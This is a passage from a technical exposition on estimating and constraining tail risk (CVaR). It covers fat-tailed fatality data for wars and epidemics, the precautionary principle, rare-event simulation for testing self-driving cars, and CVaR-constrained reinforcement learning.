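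Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that they do not establish a power-law tail. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll is normal, fitted all 72 epidemics well, while a power law fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. Samples simulated from the log-normal distribution were indistinguishable from the real record on every diagnostic that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The estimated tail index fell as the threshold rose, from 2.9 at 33,000 deaths to 2.2 at 360,000 and below 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal distribution produces this pattern because its limiting index is 0, and its mean is finite even if deaths are not capped at the world population.

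A finite mean can still be large. When COVID-19 had killed a million people, Corral compared the final tolls predicted by three approaches. The average of past epidemics that reached a million deaths was 21 million, the log-normal distribution gave 109 million, and the power law gave infinity. Corral offered this only as an exercise and thought 109 million looked far too high. But it shows that whether a CVaR meets a ceiling can depend on a choice among three descriptions that cannot be distinguished from the data available. If the ceiling were just above 21 million deaths, the average of past epidemics would put the CVaR under it, the log-normal would put it at more than five times the ceiling, and the power law would put it above any finite ceiling.

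Corral also objected to resampling as a remedy for missing events. Removing recorded epidemics at random shows how much the estimate depends on each of them, but it cannot correct for some kinds of epidemic being missing more often than others. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and it omits at least ten in Spain that each killed more than 10,000 people.

The same objection applies to the war study, where 504 of the 565 conflicts date from after 1500. It weakens the tail index estimate less here, because Cirillo and Taleb found values of 1.41 for original tolls and 1.47 for rescaled ones when they used only those later conflicts. The objection that a different curve might fit the data is harder to answer, because a log-normal fit might also have passed the goodness-of-fit test that theirs passed.

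### What the upper bound contributes

Cirillo and Taleb report that their conclusions hold for any $H$ between 6 and 9 billion. Raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion increases the shadow mean only from 36.9 to 40.4 million. This range covers any reasonable doubt about the size of the world population, but not doubt about whether a war could kill nearly all of it or how quickly the probabilities fall as tolls approach the limit. Corral argues that both affect the result and that an analyst cannot simply assume how quickly the probabilities fall.

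The effect is easy to calculate by keeping the fitted $\xi$ and $\sigma$ and changing only the treatment of the limit:

| Treatment of the largest tolls | Mean toll above 145,000 |
|---|---|
| Smooth transformation, $H$ = 7.2 billion | 30.5 million |
| Smooth transformation, $H$ = 2 billion | 18.7 million |
| Discard all outcomes above 7.2 billion | 21.4 million |
| Count all outcomes above 7.2 billion as 7.2 billion | 34.4 million |

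If no war could kill more than two billion people, the shadow mean would be almost the same as the sample mean of 17.7 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the smooth version because discarding outcomes creates a "cliff", where the probability density drops abruptly to zero. That is a sensible mathematical preference, but the record of wars doesn't support one shape over another at tolls of several billion.

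The expected cost of nuclear accidents also depends on the largest accident assumed possible. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents since 1946. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of their total cost. The paper estimates a tail index of about 1.8 for accidents after 1980. The expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion a year if one could cost ten times as much.

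A chance constraint avoids this difficulty. The fitted tail implies that about 11% of conflicts above the threshold kill more than ten million people at today's population, and this figure hardly changes with the upper bound. The data can therefore support a limit on how often large wars occur much better than a limit on their mean toll, although a limit on frequency ignores how deadly the largest wars are.

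### Has war declined?

All these estimates pool wars from many centuries, which would be misleading if war had changed. Steven Pinker and others have argued that it has, pointing to the "long peace" among major powers since 1945. Cirillo and Taleb reply that the period is too short to tell. By their count, conflicts with at least five million deaths have started 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one is not unusual.

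If such wars happen at random at that rate, the chance of sixty quiet years is 52%. If the rate had halved, it would be 72%. The quiet period therefore favours the halved rate by odds of only 1.4 to 1. This supports the authors' more cautious statement, that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. Because the test could not have detected a halving, it gives little support to their closing remark that humanity has been as violent as usual over the last 500 years, or to the claim in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing.

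Studies restricted to modern wars have better data but fewer events. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) compares the post-war record with simulated histories in which nothing changes. It counts only five large wars between states from 1940 to 2003, which is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one in about 5 years to one in about 40. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which covers wars from 1816 to 2007, finds some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards, but none when it uses untransformed war sizes.

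For a ceiling, it matters whether wars have become rarer or less deadly. If wars became half as frequent but no less deadly, expected deaths per year would halve, while the tail index and the mean toll per war would stay the same. If wars also became less deadly, the pooled estimate would be too high. But it could just as well be too low, because modern wars can spread across the world, unlike Roman ones. The tail can become heavier even when ordinary losses decline. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, while the tail became much heavier.

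### Excluding ruin instead of pricing it

If the mean depends on a limit that nobody can observe, one response is to stop calculating it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should exclude risks of ruin whatever the benefits. They define ruin as harm that is both irreversible and systemic, such as human extinction. For local harms, even large ones, they accept ordinary cost–benefit analysis.

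Their first argument is that small risks of ruin add up when repeated. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. After 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 30,000 it is 95%. Ruin also ends the process, so later gains cannot make up for it.

The second argument is that destroying everything is worse than ten times destroying a tenth of everything, because it also removes the whole future. Taleb and colleagues treat this loss as infinite, so any non-zero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. In the shadow mean, by contrast, the death of all 7.2 billion people counts as exactly ten times the death of 720 million, which keeps the mean finite. On the precautionary view, the limit on the number of deaths therefore does not limit the loss. CVaR is again infinite whenever ruin is possible, so any ceiling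 on CVaR prohibits every action that carries a risk of ruin.

Any prohibition on outcomes is hard to apply because few plans have exactly zero probability of catastrophe, and here the same is true of refusing to act. Banning a crop might, by some unlikely chain of events, lead to a famine and then a world war. If every option has an infinite expected loss, the rule cannot rank them, and the only way to choose is to compare how likely each is to lead to ruin, which requires the probabilities that the rule was meant to do without.

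Taleb and colleagues rely on such judgements. They restrict the rule to "genuine" risks and say that some classes of risk are "practically of probability zero", because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But anyone alive to make this inference would find that the earth had survived, however high the risk had been. They also leave small-scale nuclear power to cost–benefit analysis because they judge its harms to be local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops because those can spread. Someone who gave a higher probability to global harm from reactors, or a lower one to global harm from crops, would apply the rule differently.

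They answer that studying how the parts of a system are connected can often establish whether harm can spread, without an estimate of how likely it is. A pathogen that passes between people can spread worldwide, whereas the damage from a collapsing bridge stays local. This helps when the record contains no catastrophe, because the connections are visible beforehand. But most things that could spread never do, so justifying a prohibition this way still requires deciding how improbable a path to ruin must be before it can be ignored. The repetition argument depends on a similar judgement, because if each new risk is half as likely to cause ruin as the last, starting from one in 10,000, the total chance never exceeds one in 5,000.

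## Self-driving cars and simulated crashes

Engineers can run a traffic simulator millions of times and make rare crashes common. They need simulation because real driving produces evidence about deaths very slowly. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-event bound, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

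Estimating the death rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. To get within 20% of the true rate, a tester needs to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so putting an upper bound on the injury rate takes only about four million miles without an injury.

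### What 271 million miles can settle

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The approximate counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
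|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Even in the last row, which compares three crashes with 58, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. In an earlier peer-reviewed study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The company analyses its own record, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data.

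Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Driving that distance without a death would fall just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that the cars' fatality rate is below the national rate. A single death would raise the required mileage to about 435 million.

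Almost every mile passes without harm, so a ceiling on the CVaR of harm per mile amounts to a limit on expected harm. Suppose one death counts as much as 100 injuries. At the national rates of 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, deaths then account for 59% of expected harm. Road data can be enough to estimate the harm from injuries while the larger share, from deaths, remains uncertain.

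The record also pools every version of Waymo's software. The zero-event bound assumes the plan stays the same, so strictly speaking each new version starts again from zero miles. A simulator can test a new version before it carries any passengers.

### Weighting the simulated crashes

Simulating ordinary traffic would save time and lives, but most of the runs would still contain no crash. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight to make up for it. Let $f(s)$ be the probability density of scenario $s$ in the simulator's model of traffic, and $q(s)$ its density under the distribution that the tester actually draws from, called the proposal. If scenario $s_i$ produces a loss $X_i$, the function in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula becomes

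$$\hat g(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,(X_i-\eta)_+ .$$

A scenario that the proposal produces 100 times too often gets one hundredth of the weight, so the weighted sum is correct on average. Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*, use this estimate in place of the ordinary sample average. The estimate requires $q$ to be positive wherever $f$ is positive and the loss exceeds $\eta$, because weighting cannot correct for scenarios that are never sampled.

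The plan that loses 10,000 with probability 0.0001 has a CVaR of 20 at $\alpha = 0.95$. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of catastrophes is one, with a standard deviation of one, so the relative error is about 100%.

Suppose that an ideal proposal produces the catastrophe in half of the runs, each time with a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. The tester sees 5,000 catastrophes, give or take 50, a relative error of 1%, so the estimated CVaR is 20, give or take 0.2. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs to match this precision.

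### A confident answer that is too low

A tester cannot construct the ideal proposal distribution without already knowing which scenarios end in catastrophe and their total probability. A poorly chosen one can give worse estimates than ordinary simulation.

Suppose the catastrophe has two causes. With probability 0.00002 another car cuts in sharply and the self-driving car fails to brake. With probability 0.00008 it hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A tester who has thought only of the first cause builds a proposal in which cut-in crashes happen in half the runs, but pedestrian crashes happen once in a million runs instead of 80 times.

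In 99% of batches of 10,000 runs, no pedestrian crash appears. The tester reports a CVaR of 4 with a relative error of 1%, and the plan passes a ceiling of 10, although its true CVaR is 20. In the other 1% of batches, a pedestrian crash appears with a weight of 80 and the estimate jumps to about 1,600. The average over all batches is still 20, so the method is unbiased even though nearly every batch gives a wrong estimate. Ordinary simulation with the same number of runs would have produced at least one pedestrian crash 55% of the time.

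As a precaution, testers often draw some of the runs from the unaltered traffic model. If a tenth of the runs come from that model, no weight can exceed 10, so the estimate can no longer jump to 1,600. But testers would still miss the pedestrian crashes in about nine batches out of ten.

### Searching for a better proposal

In the cross-entropy method, the tester searches for a proposal in rounds. The tester chooses a family of distributions, draws scenarios from one of them, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and refits the distribution to those, using weights to correct for how they were drawn. The next round draws from the refitted distribution and so produces more dangerous scenarios. The method is named after its measure of fit, which is how far the proposal is from the ideal one.

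For example, let a single normally distributed number $Z$ describe how aggressively other cars behave, with a crash whenever $Z$ exceeds 3.72. That has a probability of 0.0001. The proposals are normal distributions with the same spread and a different mean, and each round keeps the worst 10% of draws:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Draws kept | Mean for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 1.28 | 1.75 |
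| 2 | 1.75 | above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | above 3.72 | 3.96 |

In the third round, more than 10% of draws are crashes, so the tester keeps all the crashes. With the final proposal, about 60% of runs end in a crash, and 10,000 runs give a relative error of about 2%.

The result depends on the family of proposals. If crashes also happened whenever $Z$ fell below −3.72, the dangerous draws would be split equally between the two tails and have a mean of zero, so the search would never leave its starting point. A mixture of two normal distributions would solve this, provided the tester knew to use one.

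In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of I-80 in California. Five cars with behaviour learned from recordings of real traffic surrounded the self-driving car. Each scenario had about 500 parameters, including those for the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving behaviour. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. In scenarios drawn from the final proposal distributions, the other cars boxed in the self-driving car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

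This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, a much smaller gain than in the example with one number. At the strictest threshold for one driving system, 100,000 weighted runs gave a probability of 19.8 in a million with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary runs gave 20 with a standard error of 14.1.

For a second system, which drove from camera images, the weighted estimates were lower than the ordinary ones at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the weighted estimate was 190 in a million and the ordinary one was 432, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain some of this pattern, since estimates at different thresholds share the same runs, but a proposal distribution that undersampled some kinds of danger would also produce it. O'Kelly and colleagues had restricted the search to keep the weights stable and the simulated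 drivers realistic, so some dangerous scenarios may have been hard to reach.

In a follow-up, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used adaptive importance sampling to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driving system. They treated the system as a black box, using only its responses to traffic, without needing access to its code.

### Multilevel splitting

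Multilevel splitting does not use weights based on densities, which helps when the tester can run a simulator but cannot calculate how probable a scenario is. The tester sets increasingly dangerous levels, such as gaps to the nearest car of 20, 10, 5 and zero metres. Whenever a run reaches a level, the tester copies its state and continues the copies with fresh random numbers. Runs that never reach the level are not copied or continued.

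The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities of passing each level. If a tenth of runs pass each of four levels, the product is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. With 2,500 runs at each level, or 10,000 in all, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 2{,}500}} = 12\%.$$

This assumes that the runs at each level are independent. In practice many descend from the same few ancestors, so the true error is larger. The levels also have to track progress toward the crash. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may not register on any measure of danger until a second before the impact. Splitting then barely helps, because the runs that are about to end in a crash look just like the others.

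### Training the surrounding traffic

Importance sampling is less reliable for long drives because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose each step contributes a factor of 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Both factors are close to 1, but after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten steps a second, the mean squared weight is about 21,000 instead of 1, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

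Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced this problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, and a neural network determines when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. At all other steps the weight is 1. The researchers also discarded the uncritical moments from the network's training data, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in a preliminary task where the aim was only to cause crashes. A network trained on all the data did not improve.

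They measured the speed-up by the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% around the crash rate:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
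| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100. The reduction was smaller than the increase in crashes because the crashes had very unequal weights.

Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results on this highway against 234 million ordinary simulated tests, and the crash rates agreed. At a rate of 0.158 crashes per million tests, the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to check the overall rate roughly, but the comparisons by crash type and impact speed are based on a handful of cases each.

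One proposal in their experiments failed. When the researchers trained the network on scenarios it had generated itself, crashes became steadily more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Without a large set of ordinary runs for comparison, a tester might have taken the rising number of crashes as a sign of success. The researchers solved the problem by generating the training scenarios with a separate, fixed rule.

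The test-track results had no such comparison. A real car drove on an empty track while its software reacted to simulated cars, and nobody could repeat that 20 million times in ordinary traffic. If the estimate is a simple weighted average, reaching the required precision in 117 tests implies that at least a fifth of them ended in a crash and that the weights were fairly equal. A very good proposal could achieve this, but so could one that missed a cause of crashes, because the stated precision is calculated from the same 117 weights, which would probably not include a rare, heavily weighted crash.

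### Choosing a decision as well as testing it

So far, the tester has looked for dangers in a fixed driving system. An optimiser compares many decisions, and each may have different dangers. *Combining Retrospective Approximation with Importance Sampling for Optimising Conditional Value at Risk* (Deo, Murthy and Sarker, 2022) gives the example of a loss $\theta x_1 + (1-\theta)x_2$. Extreme losses come mostly from $x_2$ when $\theta = 0.2$ and mostly from $x_1$ when $\theta = 0.8$. A proposal distribution built for the first decision seldom produces the extreme losses of the second, so the second may look safe. An optimiser that minimises estimated CVaR would then tend to choose it, much as an investor tends to choose a portfolio that was lucky in the sample.

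The best proposal depends on the best decision, which is not known until the optimiser has solved the problem. Retrospective approximation handles this circularity in stages. The optimiser solves the problem with few samples, adjusts the proposal to suit the solution, and then solves the problem again with more samples, starting from that solution.

Deo and Murthy describe two ways to build the proposals. The first finds the "dominating points", which are the most likely ways for a large loss to happen, and centres part of the proposal on each one. In the example with aggressive drivers, the only dominating point is $Z = 3.72$. This approach requires light-tailed inputs and is practical only if the dominating points are few and easy to find. A complicated loss can have many, and they change with every decision.

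The second approach stretches ordinary samples by multiplying the largest component of each by a fixed factor and the smaller ones by less. With a factor of 2 and a loss that grows in proportion to its inputs, the sample (9, 1) becomes about (18, 1.23). If large losses usually come from one component while the other stays small, the stretched samples preserve this pattern. The same transformation can therefore be used for many decisions, and it also works for some heavy-tailed inputs. Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives*, had earlier used the similarity between moderate and extreme losses to extrapolate CVaR from lower quantiles.

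Under the conditions of either approach, the saving over ordinary simulation grows almost in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so it does not determine the size of the saving at a particular level such as 0.999. In a test at that level with five inputs, Deo and colleagues found that the stretched samples gave much smaller errors than ordinary ones across a range of decisions.

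The stretching method suits portfolios better than cars. It requires the loss to keep growing roughly as a power of its inputs, which a loss capped at 10,000, like the plan's, cannot do. Like the fitted tails in the hedging experiments, it also relies on extreme losses arising in the same way as moderate ones, so it would not suit a car that handles every moderate cut-in but fails when low sun blinds its camera.

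### The tail of the simulator

Even a perfect proposal only gives the CVaR of the simulated world. In the example with two causes, suppose that real pedestrians step out from behind vans five times as often as simulated ones. The true CVaR is then 84, but the simulation gives 20 with a relative error of 1%. More runs would only bring the estimate closer to 20.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated from data. The most important behaviour to model, what drivers do in the last seconds before a collision, is also the hardest to estimate because crashes are rare. Feng and colleagues put the human crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles, so a recording of half a million miles of traffic would contain about one crash. The behaviour of simulated drivers just before a collision is therefore largely extrapolated from normal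 driving. The simulations by Feng and colleagues also varied only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left out other factors such as weather.

An inaccurate traffic model can still help engineers find faults. If the car hits a simulated pedestrian, they can look for the cause and fix it without knowing how often the situation arises. But they need that frequency to check whether the car meets a CVaR ceiling.

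Evidence that simulated crashes match real ones is indirect. O'Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated drivers trained by a similar method resembled real drivers in their speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collision rates. Feng and colleagues built their ordinary simulated traffic from real driving data and argue that it therefore represents the real world. But they used that same traffic as the benchmark for their method, so the agreement they found supports the weighting and provides little evidence that the simulator is realistic.

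Waymo started from real crashes instead. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The large reduction in serious crashes on real roads since then is consistent with these results. However, a reconstruction only includes situations in which humans crashed, so it cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

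A more direct test would be to predict the number of crashes of each type before a car goes into service and then count them. Waymo's road data are detailed enough to make this a demanding test. Its vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected at intersections (15 against an expected 404) but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against 169), so a simulator that predicted the same reduction for both would be wrong.

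The test has less power for more serious crashes. With 183 injury crashes on record, a 20% error in the predicted number would probably be detectable. With three crashes involving serious injury or death, any prediction from about 0.6 to 8.8 would be consistent with the record.

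## Learning agents trained under a CVaR ceiling

Engineers can use a simulator to train a driving system as well as to test one. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the expected return, which is the average total reward over an episode such as one drive. Training on expected return alone favors a policy with a small chance of disaster whenever its gains in ordinary episodes outweigh the expected loss.

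To prevent this, a designer can record losses separately from rewards and put a ceiling on their tail. Write $R$ for the return, $X$ for the total loss over an episode, and $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy. The problem is

$$\max_\theta \; E[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \le c.$$

Training an agent under a CVaR ceiling is harder than choosing a portfolio under the same ceiling, because the agent's actions affect the probabilities of its losses and the problem is generally not convex. But the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula still holds for each policy and leads to a practical training method.

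### Adjusting the policy, the threshold and the multiplier

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, replace the ceiling with a penalty. In the notation used here, their objective is

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = E[R] - \lambda\left(\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}E\big[(X-\eta)_+\big] - c\right),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of tail loss, as in the plan with a one-in-10,000 catastrophe. The algorithm looks for a policy and a threshold that make $L$ large, and for a multiplier of at least zero that makes it small. After each batch of simulated episodes it makes three adjustments:

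- It raises $\eta$ if more than $1-\alpha$ of the episodes lost more than $\eta$, and lowers it if fewer did, so that $\eta$ settles near VaR.
- It gives each episode a score of $R - \lambda(X-\eta)_+/(1-\alpha)$ and changes the policy to make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely.
- It raises $\lambda$ if the estimated CVaR is above $c$ and lowers it if the estimate is below, stopping at zero.

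Suppose $\alpha = 0.95$, $\eta = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. An episode with a return of 30 and a loss of 9 scores 30. If the loss were 14, the score would be $30 - 0.5 \times 4/0.05 = -10$, and training would make the policy less likely to repeat the actions that led to that loss.

The threshold moves fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier, so the threshold and the policy can each settle while the slower quantities barely change. Chow and his co-authors prove that the process converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall, if losses are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly below the ceiling, and some other conditions hold. They also report that, in a test on an advertising problem, the approach kept worst-case revenue above a company's yearly target.

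Rare catastrophes make the multiplier erratic. Suppose a policy loses 10,000 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise loses nothing, so that its CVaR is 100 against a ceiling of 25. About 95% of batches of 100 episodes contain no catastrophe, and each of those lowers the multiplier by an amount proportional to 25. A batch with one catastrophe has an estimated CVaR of 2,000, which raises the multiplier by an amount proportional to 1,975. The multiplier rises on average, as it should, but there is a 37% chance that 2,000 episodes contain no catastrophe. In that case the multiplier falls after every batch, and once it reaches zero the agent trains as if it had no ceiling.

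### Why the agent has to remember its losses

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion, which defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. This lets an agent choose good actions one step at a time without remembering how it reached its current state. The CVaR of a whole episode has no such recursion, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already lost.

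For example, an agent loses 20 in the first step with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. In either case it then faces the same choice between a certain loss of 3 and a gamble that loses 10 with probability 20%. Its aim is to minimise the CVaR of the total at $\alpha = 0.8$:

| After losing 20 | After losing nothing | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss | Certain loss | 13 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 16 |
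| Certain loss | Gamble | 16.5 |
| Gamble | Certain loss | 12.5 |

Once the agent has lost 20, the episode is in the worst 20% whatever happens next, so only the mean of the next loss matters, and the gamble has the lower mean. If the agent has lost nothing, gambling would add losses of 10 to the tail. A policy that depends only on the current choice must treat both cases alike, so it cannot bring the CVaR below 13.

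The remedy is to add a running budget to the state, starting at $\eta$ and shrinking with every loss. For a fixed $\eta$, the term $E[(X-\eta)_+]$ is the expected overdraft at the end of the episode. The overdraft depends only on the final budget, so the ordinary recursion works again for the state and budget together. The best threshold in the example is 3. After losing 20, the agent has a budget of −17 and each further unit of loss adds a unit of overdraft, so it gambles to minimise the mean loss. If it has lost nothing, it takes the certain loss, which exactly uses up the budget, because the gamble would overdraw it by 7 with probability 20%. Finding $\eta$ requires a separate search over starting budgets.

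Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, credit this solution to Bäuerle and Ott (2011). Chow and his co-authors use a similar augmented state in the versions of their algorithm that learn during an episode. Muni and colleagues point out two practical problems with Bäuerle and Ott's solution. The agent gets no feedback until the end of the episode, when it learns its overdraft. In problems without a fixed end, the recursion's only bounded solution assigns every state a value of zero, so the values can't guide the choice of actions.

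Their version penalizes the agent at each step for any increase in the amount by which its total loss exceeds its budget. If the agent starts with a budget of 3 and loses 0, 2, 4 and 1, the older method applies a penalty of 4 at the end, while the new one applies penalties of 0, 0, 3 and 1 as the losses occur. The total is the same, so the best policy does not change. With future rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the new recursion has exactly one bounded solution, which gives the correct CVaR, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting point.

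Since the budget can take any value, the algorithm rounds it to a grid with spacing $\Delta$. The guaranteed limit on the resulting error in CVaR is

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 1,980 times the grid spacing for $\alpha = 0.95$ and 9,900 times for $\alpha = 0.99$, so stricter confidence levels need finer grids for the same guarantee. But the agent can compute the next budget from the current one with simple arithmetic, so it can use each observed step to update its estimates for every budget on the grid. A single training run then yields policies for all confidence levels.

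Muni and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. As the confidence level rose, the robot switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. They tested only problems small enough to list every state in a table, and they used CVaR as the objective rather than as a constraint. But for a fixed multiplier, a CVaR ceiling only adds the expected return to the objective, so the same budget would work.

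### Nested and long-run CVaR

Some researchers avoid the budget by using nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the immediate loss plus the nested CVaR of what follows. Nested CVaR has an ordinary recursion, but it is not the CVaR of the total loss. In the two-step example, the gamble has a CVaR of 10 on its own, so the agent always takes the certain loss and misses the best policy.

Under ordinary CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$, the adversary who reweights probabilities can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 5. Under nested CVaR, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 5 at each step, or up to 25 over two steps. For the total of 100 independent normal losses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is 20.6 and nested CVaR is 206. Muni and colleagues cite earlier findings that nested objectives often lead to overly cautious behaviour.

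But the extra caution barely affects a single rare catastrophe. If each of 100 steps carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000, both measures come to about 20. A nested ceiling mostly penalises ordinary losses that add up, so a designer who adopts it to guard against rare disasters may get an agent that is too cautious about ordinary losses.

For systems that run indefinitely, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) minimise a different measure in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, the CVaR of the loss in a single period once the system has reached a steady state. They note that this measure cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. If a power supply fails in 5% of hours, the measure is the same whether the failures are scattered or all occur in the same few weeks, but a hospital with a day of backup power could survive only scattered failures.

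### Learning from the worst episodes only

Policy gradient methods that directly minimise CVaR discard most of their data. In a batch of 400 episodes at $\alpha = 0.95$, only the worst 20 affect the policy. Fitting a curve to the tail, as in the hedging experiments, is one way to extract more information from those 20. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the discarded episodes can also be the ones the agent most needs, a problem they called "blindness to success".

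Their main example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The shortest route passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The average loss to the guard across all episodes is therefore only 6.4 points, and the shortest route has the highest expected return. But in the worst 5% of episodes the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the longer route has a much lower CVaR.

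An untrained agent wanders and usually reaches neither the target nor the guard. It sometimes finds the long route, which it should learn to take, but those episodes go well. The agent learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, so these successes do not affect the policy.

Learning can even stop altogether. Each episode in the tail contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the estimated VaR. If many episodes share the same worst loss, VaR equals that loss, every excess is zero and the gradient vanishes. During training in the maze, as many as 90% of episodes had identical low returns. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction $\beta$ of episodes, larger than $1-\alpha$, share the worst result, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates on batches of $N$ episodes is at most

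$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-(1-\alpha))^2}.$$

For $\beta = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.95$ and batches of 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

Their solution starts with $\alpha = 0$, which makes the objective the ordinary mean, and gradually raises $\alpha$ to the target, so successful episodes count early in training. It also uses a version of the cross-entropy method to make dangerous conditions more common, such as by placing the guard more often. The agent learned the long route, which the standard method never found. In a driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car in front. An agent trained on expected return had an accident, and the standard CVaR agent stayed needlessly far back. The sampling part of the method works only if the designer can control the dangerous conditions.

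*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) presents a more recent method that needs no such control. It uses the fact that CVaR is an average of VaR over stricter levels. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a step-by-step recursion if the agent keeps adjusting its target quantile. Suppose the 95th percentile of the agent's future loss is 12 and it loses 5 in the first step. That leaves 7 of the 12, and if 7 is the 80th percentile of the loss from its new position, the agent targets the 80th percentile from there.

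A neural network predicts these quantiles and learns from every step of every episode, including successful ones. Luo and Delage combine the resulting gradient with the usual CVaR gradient. The policy takes only the current state as input, so it cannot use the budget but is easier to train.

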